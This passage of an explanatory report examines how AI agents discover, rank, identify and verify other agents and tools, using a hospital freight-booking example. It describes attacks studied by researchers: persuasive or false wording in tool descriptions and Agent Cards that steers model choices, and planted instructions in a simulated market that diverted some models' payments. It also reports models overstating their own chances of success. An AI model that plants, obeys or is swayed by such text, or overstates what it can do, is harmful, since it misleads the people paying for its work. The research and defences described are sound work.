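These scores are too low in one respect, because ToolRet accepts only the tools that its source data listed as correct, even where others do the same job. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for equivalent tools in a version of the benchmark with fuller descriptions. They found at least one for 67.9% of the steps in its queries. Crediting these equivalents raised nDCG@10 by five to seven points on average. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer model, then scored between 49 and 59 depending on the type of tool. The size of the correction is less certain than its direction, because no person checked the equivalents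 and adding correct answers could only raise the scores under their method.

Shi and colleagues defended the stricter rule by arguing that similar tools differ in their inputs and scope, and that a good search should find the most suitable one. For the purchasing agent, a second refrigerated carrier is a good search result. The differences that matter most to the hospital are price and reliability, which neither scoring method measures.

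In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring reliability by running the candidates. They collected 9,759 agents from public platforms, ran the 20 best textual matches for each task, and had a language model grade the output. On a sample of 500 runs, the model's grades agreed with human judgements 96.7% of the time. The best search model scored 37.5 on concrete tasks and 23.1 on general descriptions of a goal, this time counting only the first five search results.

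Reranking helped somewhat. When Wu and colleagues put 20 candidates for concrete tasks in random order, the list scored 51.0. The best reranker, which used GPT-5.2, reached 64.6, while one small reranker scored 48.1, worse than random order. The benchmark may understate how far descriptions and performance diverge, because a capable agent with a poor description might never reach the top 20 and so never be run. Wu and colleagues also gave an agent less credit for a task that it completed but didn't advertise.

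### What happens as the catalogue grows

In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026), Gillespie and Perry of the software company Superhuman tested how a larger catalogue affects the final choice. They used the 110 agents and 584 tools of a working office assistant. Each request, such as one to email the team about a deadline, described a need without naming a tool. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's chosen tools that were right with the share of the right tools that it chose.

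| Model | 120 tools | 325 tools | 584 tools | 584 tools, shortlist of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.4% | 50.4% | 40.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.1% | 48.7% | 42.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.8% | 57.0% | 45.9% | 55.9% |

Using an embedding model to pick a shortlist recovered 10 to 11 points for each model. The shortlist also helped on 1,435 real requests, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 27.9% to 44.4%. One reason is that fewer requests meant for specialised agents went to general-purpose ones. These mistakes made up 19% of GPT-5.4's choices from the full catalogue but only 4% of its choices from a shortlist.

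Better search would not remove all the errors. When Gillespie and Perry put every correct tool on the shortlist, GPT-5.4 still scored only 68.8% with the full catalogue, down from 79.0% with the smallest one. Part of this drop is harmless to a buyer, because the average number of acceptable tools per request rose from 1.6 to 3.2 and a model loses marks for naming only one of them, even though the hospital needs only one truck. The rest comes from confusion between similar tools.

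A shortlist can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.4 scored 32.8% when BM25 picked the 20 tools, less than it scored with no shortlist, because the office tools share so much vocabulary. In Wu and colleagues' collection, however, BM25 did about as well on concrete tasks as a good general embedding model. Catalogue operators therefore need to test search methods on their own catalogues.

The best length for a shortlist is also uncertain. *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (2026) reports that, on ToolRet, lengthening the shortlist from 10 to 50 candidates raised the share of queries with a correct tool on the list from 69.4% to 83.9%. But the share with a correct first choice fell from 44.6% to 39.8%. Gillespie and Perry found no significant difference between 20 and 50 candidates.

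### How wording and order change the choice

When several services do the same thing, their descriptions may determine which one the model uses. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by offering models two copies of one tool, in both orders, with the description of one copy edited. The single addition that worked best was a claim that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose", with an instruction to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one.

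Less blatant additions also worked. When one copy's description included the words "actively maintained", GPT-4.1 used that copy in 79.7% of cases and the other in 18.6%. When one description named Google as the developer, the figures were 66.7% and 46.5%, which total more than 100% because the model could call both copies. Qwen2.5-7B responded less to the claim about maintenance and not at all to Google's name. Across all ten models in the full comparison, tools with the assertive wording were used in 81.8% of cases and the other copies in 7.3%. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, BitAgent-8B, Hammer2.1-7B, ToolACE-2-8B, watt-tool-8B and xLAM-2-8B.

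The order of the tools affected which one a model used, even without any edits. GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly.

The copies were identical, so users lost nothing in these tests. The results show what influences a model's choice between otherwise identical tools, but they don't show that GPT-4.1 would choose a clearly worse one. The test cases may also be less varied than they look. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* reports that 68.8% of the rows in the benchmark the cases came from repeat another row's tool name and description.

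Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the hospital's situation. It simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. A customer's score was the value of the order minus its price, and the value counted only if the order met every requirement. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three open models, GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b.

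When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible score. With an ordinary keyword search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

Position in the search results had little effect on the stronger models, but the small Qwen3-4b chose the third restaurant 57.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, although it had strongly favoured the first of two identical tools in Faghih and colleagues' test. A model's bias towards the top of a list therefore seems to depend on the task.

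The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Every model chose the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. Even the most balanced result, from GPT-4.1 with contractors, was 60% for the first and 13.3% for the third. Always taking the first acceptable offer rewards speed over price and quality. For example, a booking API that replies in a fraction of a second would beat a freight agent that spends ten seconds working out a cheaper route. Taking the first acceptable offer is sensible when offers are alike and waiting would do harm.

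Some businesses in the simulation also made false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards and customer reviews, or planted instructions for the customer's agent. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The planted instructions often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Models of the same period differed so much that it is risky to apply any of these figures to newer ones, such as the GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash used in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*.

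### Who gains from the ranking

If agents tend to take the first option, whoever runs the registry can sell the top place. A carrier that pays $15 per booking for that place and adds the fee to its price lowers the hospital's expected value by $15. In its favour, paid placement lets a newcomer buy attention it has not yet had the chance to earn, and a good service has more reason to pay than a poor one because its customers return.

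Popularity can have a similar effect without any payment. The *ARD Specification* mentions usage patterns among the signals a search service can use. Suppose a registry ranks two freight agents by past bookings, and the one on top receives 80 of every 100 new bookings. The established agent starts with 300 bookings and the new one with none. At 100 new bookings a week, the totals after ten weeks are 1,100 and 200, and the gap keeps growing.

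Counting only successful bookings still ranks the new agent below the established one, even if the new agent is better. If the new agent fails in 2% of bookings and the established one in 9%, the established agent still completes about 73 bookings a week and the new one about 20. Comparing success rates would solve this problem.

A registry operator may also run its own agents. It can place them first or choose ranking signals that favour them, and a customer who sees only the final order can't tell that it has done so. In web search, the European Commission fined Google in 2017 for giving its own comparison-shopping service better placement than rival services.

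### Remedies and their limits

| Problem | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A good description hides poor performance | Run a small trial before booking | Trials cost money and may not resemble the job |
| Persuasive wording | Rewrite descriptions neutrally before the model reads them | False factual claims survive |
| Preference for a position in the list | Repeat the choice with the list in different orders | The cost rises with each repetition |
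| Preference for the first proposal | Collect offers until a deadline, then compare them | Urgent jobs can't always wait |
| Paid placement | Label it in a field that agents can read and ignore | The registry has to label honestly |
| Popularity feedback | Rank by success rate and reserve some places for newcomers | Some customers get an untested agent |
| A registry favours its own agents | Query several registries and rank the combined results | The registries may share an operator |

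Running candidates on test tasks before reranking them has shown little benefit so far. Wu and colleagues had language models write short test tasks, ran the candidates on them and gave the answers to four rerankers. On 100 general task descriptions, three of the rerankers gained only 0.4% to 1.6% and the fourth, which used GPT-5.2, lost 2.7%, though Wu and colleagues call the improvement substantial.

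*ToolTweak* (2025) describes a defence called neutral rewriting, in which the agent's model paraphrases each tool's description and removes opinions before choosing a tool. This should delete phrases like "the most effective function", but the attack in the same paper tells a language model to put the bias into factual-sounding claims that are hard to remove. "Actively maintained" and a false temperature range are both claims of this kind, and someone has to check them against evidence.

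*BiasBusters* (2025) measures order effects with groups of five interchangeable APIs, running each query five times and rotating the list each time. An agent could reduce these effects by doing the same and taking the most frequent choice, but this requires five times as many runs. It may take less computation for the language model to extract the price and terms from each offer and leave the final comparison to a few lines of ordinary code. The code can compute expected values, which do not depend on the order in which the offers arrive.

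The same calculation gives some protection against a biased registry, because the purchasing agent can ignore the order of the results. But the agent needs a second registry, run by a different operator, to find a carrier that the first one left out.

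## How identity and authority are proved

Suppose the purchasing agent picks the established freight agent, run by the fictional carrier Coldhaul, and is about to pay $195. Anyone could copy Coldhaul's Agent Card to a similar-looking domain and collect the money. Before paying, the purchasing agent needs evidence that the program it has reached holds the key for Coldhaul's domain, that Coldhaul the company operates it, and that it runs the software the hospital has dealt with before. The freight agent needs evidence that the hospital authorised the purchase. Proving one of these four claims does not prove the others.

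Most of the proofs rely on digital signatures. An operator generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key, so something else has to connect that key to a domain, a company, a piece of software or a hospital's instructions.

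### A key and a domain name

A certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a domain name. The authority usually checks this automatically by giving the applicant a random code to publish in the domain's DNS records or on its website, which only someone who controls the domain can do. When the purchasing agent connects, Coldhaul's server sends its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange. If both signatures are valid, the purchasing agent has reached whoever holds the key for `agents.coldhaul.example`.

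Most software trusts dozens of certificate authorities, any of which can issue a certificate for any domain. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* (2026) explains two additions to DNS that reduce this risk. DNSSEC signs DNS records in a chain that starts at the DNS root, and DANE ties a server's certificate to those signed records. Coldhaul would publish its certificate's digest in DNS, and the purchasing agent would reject any certificate with a different digest, whichever authority had issued it. If the domain has no valid DNSSEC signatures, the client must ignore the DANE record and rely on the ordinary certificate check.

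None of these measures stops a fraudster from using a lookalike domain. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. A fraudster who registers a domain similar to the supplier's can get a valid certificate for it. DNSSEC and DANE would then correctly confirm that the certificate belongs to the fraudster's domain.

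### The organisation behind the name

For a higher fee, some certificate authorities also check that a company legally exists and put its name in the certificate. Operators rarely use these certificates for agents, according to Courtney and colleagues. An operator can also give its Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks use to identify companies. Anyone can copy this public code, so somebody still has to check that the applicant is the company it identifies.

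Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials, both standards of the World Wide Web Consortium, handle identity and authority separately. A DID is an identifier that leads to a document listing its owner's public keys. Some DIDs depend on a domain name, some on a blockchain, and some consist only of an encoded key, so an operator can have one without owning a domain. A verifiable credential is a signed statement by an issuer about the owner of an identifier. A transport regulator could sign one stating that the owner of Coldhaul's DID holds a haulage licence. The freight agent would present the credential and sign a fresh random number from the purchasing agent, to show that it holds the DID's private key and hasn't merely copied the credential. The purchasing agent would check both signatures, the expiry date and whether the regulator had withdrawn the credential.

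This works only if the purchasing agent already has the regulator's public key and a reason to trust the regulator's checks. A credential from an unknown issuer is no better evidence than the freight agent's own description of itself.

Credentials can also record the arrangement between the hospital and the software firm that runs its purchasing agent. If the firm registers the agent under its own domain, outsiders see only the firm's name. Courtney and colleagues suggest that a customer such as the hospital sign a credential authorising the firm to register the agent on its behalf, so that both names appear.

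### The software that is running

An operator can replace the model behind its agent without changing the agent's domain or the company name. One remedy is to require the operator to declare each version in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove entries without detection.

The log's operator computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until a single root digest covers the whole log. With four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and *H* as the function that computes digests, the root is

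*R* = *H*( *H*(*H*(*a*), *H*(*b*)), *H*(*H*(*c*), *H*(*d*)) )

To prove that *b* is in the log, the operator supplies *H*(*a*) and the combined digest of *c* and *d*. The client computes the remaining digests and compares the result with the signed root. A proof takes one digest per level, so for a log of a billion entries it contains about 30 digests, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. Coldhaul can also watch the log for registrations of its domain that it never made.

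A log proves that an operator declared version 4.2.0 on a certain date, but not that the server is running it, because the operator could register one program and run another.

Hardware attestation lets a caller check which program a service is running. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor computes a digest of the program as it loads, then uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign the digest together with a random number from the caller. The caller checks the manufacturer's certificate for that key and compares the digest with the one for the version it expects.

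With attestation, the caller knows which program was loaded, provided the manufacturer is honest and nobody has broken the chip's protection, as researchers have done several times. The caller doesn't know whether the program is any good. Attestation also doesn't detect text that the agent reads later, such as a rate sheet with a planted instruction, because that text doesn't change the program's digest. Many agents send their requests to a model on another company's servers, and an attestation from the agent's own machine doesn't cover that model. Attestation is therefore most useful where the operator runs both the program and the model on protected hardware.

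### The principal's authority

The freight agent may be able to identify the program that contacted it but not verify whether the hospital agreed to pay. A delegation token is a forgery-resistant permission that one party passes to another. Tokens suited to a chain of agents let each holder add conditions but not remove them.

Google researchers published a simple design of this kind, macaroons, in 2014. Suppose the hospital's payment service has a secret key *K*. It creates a token with an identifier *id* and a first condition *c*₁, and seals them with HMAC, a digest that depends on a secret key:

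*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

A token contains the identifier, the conditions so far and only the latest seal. Anyone who holds *s*₁ can add a condition and compute *s*₂, but nobody can work backwards from *s*₂ to *s*₁. For one booking, the chain runs as follows:

1. The payment service gives the purchasing agent a token with the condition *c*₁: at most $1,000, for refrigerated transport, valid until Friday.
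2. The purchasing agent adds *c*₂: at most $195, payable to Coldhaul, for Thursday's booking. It sends the new token to the freight agent and keeps its own.
3. The freight agent presents the token for payment. The payment service recomputes every seal from *K*, compares the last one, and pays only if the charge meets all the conditions.

The freight agent would gain nothing by adding its own condition, "at most $5,000", because the service enforces every condition and the lowest limit applies: min($1,000, $195, $5,000) = $195. If the agent deleted *c*₂, the last seal would no longer match.

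However, the lowest limit caps each token separately, not their total. The purchasing agent could give three carriers copies limited to $400 each, or $1,200 from a $1,000 permission, and a dishonest carrier could present the same token twice. The payment service therefore has to keep a running total for each original token, which it can do because all the copies carry the same identifier. The purchasing agent can prevent a thief from using a stolen token by requiring whoever presents it to also sign with Coldhaul's key.

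Only the payment service has *K*, so only it can check a macaroon, and the freight agent must ask it before sending a truck. Newer designs such as Biscuit use public-key signatures, which any recipient can check. Courtney and colleagues instead point to OAuth token exchange, an existing standard in which an agent asks an authorisation server for a new token at each hand-over. This fits the login systems companies already have, but the server must be available each time, and the new token's limits are narrower only if the server's policy requires it.

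A valid token proves that the hospital authorised purchases of this kind, but not that it wanted this particular truck. If planted text led the purchasing agent to book a truck nobody needed, the token would still be valid, and the loss would be limited to $195.

### One registration through the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) combines several of these mechanisms, but two different designs share the name. One, described in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), gives each agent a name with six parts: its protocol, agent name, capability, provider, version and any extra label, as in `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`. A caller sends the name to a central service, which looks up the agent, checks its certificate and returns its address. The design needs a new authority, similar to the body that coordinates domain names,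 to decide which provider may use a name such as AcmeCorp.

The second version avoids this by using domain names that operators already own. Courtney and colleagues' draft of April 2026, which all four of the original paper's authors co-wrote, reduces the name to a version and a domain. It leaves searching to other services and checking to each caller. On 23 June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it intended to launch a project on this basis. The project formally joined the foundation on 10 November, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026).

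Under the April draft, Coldhaul would register its freight agent like this:

1. Coldhaul generates its keys and applies to a registration authority. It supplies its domain, the version number, the agent's address and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The authority has Coldhaul publish a random code to show that it controls the domain.
3. The authority obtains an identity certificate for the full name, `ans://v4.2.0.agents.coldhaul.example`, from a private certificate authority. It also obtains an ordinary server certificate for the domain, or accepts the one Coldhaul already has.
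4. The authority adds the registration to a transparency log. Any later change to the software requires a new version number and a new entry.
5. Coldhaul receives the certificates and publishes a set of DNS records, one of which points to the log entry.

It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports that the main records have since changed format to follow DNS-AID, and that ANS adds only the pointer to the log.

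### One verification, and what gets past it

When the purchasing agent connects, it can check the server at any of three levels. For Bronze, it checks the server certificate in the ordinary way. For Silver, it also compares the certificate's digest with the DANE record. For Gold, it follows the DNS pointer to the log, checks the proof that the log contains the entry, and confirms that the registration is active and lists the same certificate. The levels describe what the caller checked, so two callers can reach different levels with the same agent. During the connection, the purchasing agent can also present its own identity certificate, which gives Coldhaul's server the purchasing agent's domain and version.

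The lookalike from the $50,000 example could pass all three. The minimum registration requires only control of a domain, which a fraudster can get by buying one. A company certificate or Legal Entity Identifier would help, but both are optional. The purchasing agent also has to know which domain or company to expect, for instance from an old contract.

The check on the software version is weak too. An operator can keep two versions active at once, and because both log entries then list the same server certificate, the check can't show which version answered. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of the running software, including hardware attestation, to future work. If the log is unreachable, the caller falls back to Silver and records the downgrade, so an attacker who can block access to the log can make the caller skip the check. A hospital could reasonably refuse to make large payments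 at the lower level. The same operator may also run both the authority and the log, and could forge entries. The proposed safeguard is to publish the log's root digest regularly on an independent ledger.

The project's own site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the specifications as drafts and leaves it to applications to set what an agent may do. Some of the project's backers claim more. The Linux Foundation announcement says users will be able to verify an agent's permissions and whether its code is unchanged.

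In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) describes a supplier that secretly buys a procurement agent, keeps its domain and software, and nudges it towards the supplier's own products. He argues that ANS would reveal the change of ownership. The April draft includes checks on who controls the domain and a rule that a change of control cancels the registration. These could detect a transfer of the domain to a new owner, but would probably miss a supplier buying the company that owns the domain, because that company would still own it.

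Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and so gains from a scheme that requires them. GoDaddy employees hold three of the five seats on the project's first steering committee. It's FOSS reports that the charter requires an election within twelve months, after which no company may hold half the seats. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that a rival scheme, DNSid, also ties agents to domain names and also comes from a company in the domain business.

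### The Alibaba Cloud test

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter hierarchy with many of the same parts. Most of the team works at the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the .cn domain. At the top, an Agent Root keeps the list of approved registries. Each registry checks and registers agents, and resolvers copy the registries' entries and answer searches. A registered agent adds the registry's domain to its existing identifier, so `abc.com` becomes `abc.com.atiagent.cn`.

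| | ANS paper, 2025 | ANS draft, April 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Six parts, including capability and provider | Version and the operator's domain | Existing identifier and the registry's domain |
| Search | Built in | Left to other services | Built in |
| Basic check | Certificate and signature | Server certificate | Server and identity certificates |
| Further checks | None | DANE, then the log | The log, then DANE |

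A central root makes it easier to remove a dishonest registry everywhere at once, but it also gives its operator power over every registry and, through them, every agent. In ANS, anyone may run a registration authority, but each caller must then decide which ones to trust.

Zhang and colleagues ran registration and discovery on Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi Qianwen agent platform to show that the steps work together. They also measured the prototype's speed under load, with each component on its own server.

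| Operation | Mean | 95% finished within | 99% finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 58 ms | 127 ms | 153 ms |
| Discovery | 25 ms | 32 ms | 165 ms |

The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches per second without a visible slowdown. These are good speeds for a directory, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the system rejected impostors, whether searches found suitable agents, or how quickly cancellations reached the resolvers. They timed the search but not the caller's checks at any of the three levels. The 58 ms for registration includes proof of domain control, so the prototype probably did not have to wait for new DNS records to spread. Courtney and colleagues allow a median of two minutes for the authority's part of an ANS registration.

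### How a website recognises an agent

The booking API, in turn, must decide which visitors to serve. Websites have long identified automated visitors by their network address and by the name they give themselves, which anyone can fake. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Web Bot Auth lets a site establish which service sent a request without relying on the sender's claim.

The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own domain. The agent signs each web request, lists which parts the signature covers, and adds a `Signature-Agent` header that gives the domain. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. If the signature covers the site's name but not the contents of an order, it does not prove that the agent sent that order. The site then applies its own rules. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* lists allowing, delaying,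 challenging and blocking as options, so a verified agent may still be blocked.

Web Bot Auth is at an early stage. Its current specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is an IETF working draft. Google signs some requests from some of its agents, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google advises sites to keep the older checks as their main method. As long as genuine agents send unsigned requests, a site can't treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud.

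A valid signature identifies an agent's operator but not the principal it acts for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) says servers now receive requests from intermediaries that used to come from users. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. If a purchase she made is disputed, the shop can't prove which client approved it.

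One remedy is a hashed user ID, a code that identifies a customer's account without revealing their name. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that sites can now use these codes to act against a single account behind a shared agent. The bank could then block one of Ezra's clients and keep serving the rest. The site still relies on the agent's operator to assign the codes honestly. The code also doesn't show what the customer approved, so the shop needs a delegation token or a signed record of the order to prove that.

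### Objections to identifying every agent

A genuine identity does not show that an agent is competent, and the designers accept this. Zhang and colleagues note that a correctly registered agent may still produce unsafe output or misuse its tools. Courtney and colleagues leave audits and behaviour to separate layers run by others. Identity still matters, because a record of late deliveries, for example, is of little use unless it stays attached to the carrier that was late. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, add that an identifier helps after something has gone wrong, because an investigator can find out who is responsible and whom to contact to shut the system down.

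Chan and colleagues also propose identifying agents more finely than ANS does, with an ID for each running instance, such as a single chat session. A thousand copies of Coldhaul's version 4.2.0 share one ANS name. If planted text takes over one copy, an instance ID lets an investigator separate that copy's actions from those of the other 999. An instance ID can disappear when the session ends, so it has to be traceable to an operator who can still answer for what the agent did.

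Domain names are also cheap. If a domain costs $12 a year, a fraudster who collects $195 for one imaginary truck can buy sixteen more domains. Proof of domain control therefore protects Coldhaul's name much better than it deters a dishonest newcomer. Checking the legal entity raises the cost of starting again, although companies are not very expensive to set up either. Cheap names also make it easy to create false identities that inflate ratings in reputation systems.

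Privacy is the strongest objection, because identification can expose both operators and their customers. Competitors can see from a public log which agents a company runs and when it updates them. If an agent gives every site the same code for a customer, the sites can combine their records of that person. Using a different code for each site prevents this and still lets each site block an abuser. Some sites don't need to identify the customer. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* describes Private Access Control Tokens. A site that knows a visitor is human would issue these anonymously, and the visitor could then use them on other sites. The project has no launch date, and an anonymous token can't be used to settle a disputed payment.

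Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where an agent could have a large effect, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts people. This is a better rule than requiring them in every case. An agent that spends a hospital's money should have to show who operates it and what the hospital has authorised, but a program that looks up opening hours should not need a registered name.

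Small operators would still be at a disadvantage, even though ANS has low minimum requirements and its software handles a new registration with a single command. A company certificate, a Legal Entity Identifier and an outside security audit would all raise an agent's score in the rating services that Courtney and colleagues envisage. A large carrier already has most of these, but a two-truck firm would have to pay for them before its first booking, even if it always delivers on time.

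## How capability claims and delivered work are tested

Coldhaul's Agent Card advertises trucks that hold 2 to 8 °C for up to 12 hours. Even after confirming that Coldhaul published the card, the purchasing agent has only Coldhaul's word for the 12 hours. A2A lets an operator sign its card, but Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or text meant to sway the model that reads it. They probed 36.1 million internet domains, found 310 cards, and described ten ways to manipulate a card. For example, an operator might add an unsupported figure such as "94.7% accuracy", or list skills that look harmless separately but do damage in combination.

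They also tested whether language models could detect such cards. On a set of 260 synthetic cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the manipulations. The best model caught 97.0% of those inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the clean ones. But a model that reads only the card cannot detect a plausible lie. Checking a claim such as "up to 12 hours" requires measuring the temperature inside a truck.

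Descriptions can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares descriptions with code on 2,214 servers and reports widespread mismatches, including side effects that the descriptions omit. *Cartograph* (2026) proposes that the organisation deploying a tool use its own language model to write the description, instead of relying on the publisher's description. This removes the publisher's sales language but does not test the tool itself. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed extension to A2A and MCP, treats an agent's statement about its own capability as weak evidence and a third party's probe as strong evidence.

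### Whether agents can predict their own success

The purchasing agent could also ask the freight agent how likely it is to complete this particular job. An accurate answer would be more useful than a general claim on a card. Researchers have mostly studied such predictions on programming tasks, where automated tests can show whether an agent succeeded.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher average estimates to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

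In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row and could decline any of them. Each accepted job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the jobs so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Across 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers by the fifth one, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing. All the models chose fairly rationally given their estimates of success, so the losses came from estimates that were too high.

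In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reviewing the finished code. In one version of the review, it was told to look for bugs first. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points the average estimate was above the actual success rate.

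| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Standard review | Bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 | 39 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 55 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 34 | 20 |

A caller can correct an agent's estimates if they are consistently too high. When Kaddour and colleagues statistically rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's review estimates, the average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't help an agent tell good work from bad. Given one successful piece of code and one failed one, GPT-5.2-Codex's standard review gave the successful one the higher estimate only about 58% of the time; guessing would get 50%. Lee and See would call this poor resolution. From the corrected estimates, the caller can learn roughly how often the model succeeds overall, but little about whether it succeeded at a particular job.

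More recently, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated by 38 and 41. GLM-5.2's errors were smaller than GPT-5.2-Codex's error before starting work (35 points), but this may be due as much to easier tasks as to better self-knowledge. GLM-5.2 completed 72.8% of the easier tasks, so the most it could have overestimated by was about 27 points. Its error was about half that maximum, much like GPT-5.2-Codex's 35 points out of a possible 65.

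Training on actual outcomes does help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks. A main part of its reward was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the agent's estimate, and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.76 on average by reporting 0.6, but only 0.60 by reporting 1, so an accurate report pays best. The average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would probably fail. It had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

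A freight operator has little reason to train its agent this way, because a modest estimate may lose it the booking. A buyer could give the operator a reason by tying part of the payment to the same formula.

### What operators disclose about testing

Operators' own test results would be better evidence, but few publish them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents on 30 prominent agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. It also found capability benchmark scores for nine.

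According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety reports on the agent itself and not just on the model behind it. All four are among the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, and the other nine disclosed no such evaluations. A report on the model alone is a poor guide to how the agent will behave, because that also depends on the agent's tools, memory and instructions.

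These counts measure disclosure, and some operators may run tests that they don't publish. HubSpot, for instance, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gives no method or results. Staufer and colleagues invited every company to correct its entry and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Most of the missing information concerns safety, and the hospital would not learn from even a thorough safety report how often a freight agent books the wrong truck. It has to test for this itself or rely on somebody who has.

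### Testing before use

A useful test consists of sample jobs that resemble real ones and have known correct outcomes. For a freight agent, these could include an ordinary refrigerated booking, a delivery split between two sites, and a request for a truck on a day when none is free. In the last case, the agent should report that it can't make the booking. A trial without a truck tests only the booking. To test the refrigeration as well, the hospital has to pay for a real journey, perhaps with water in place of medicine.

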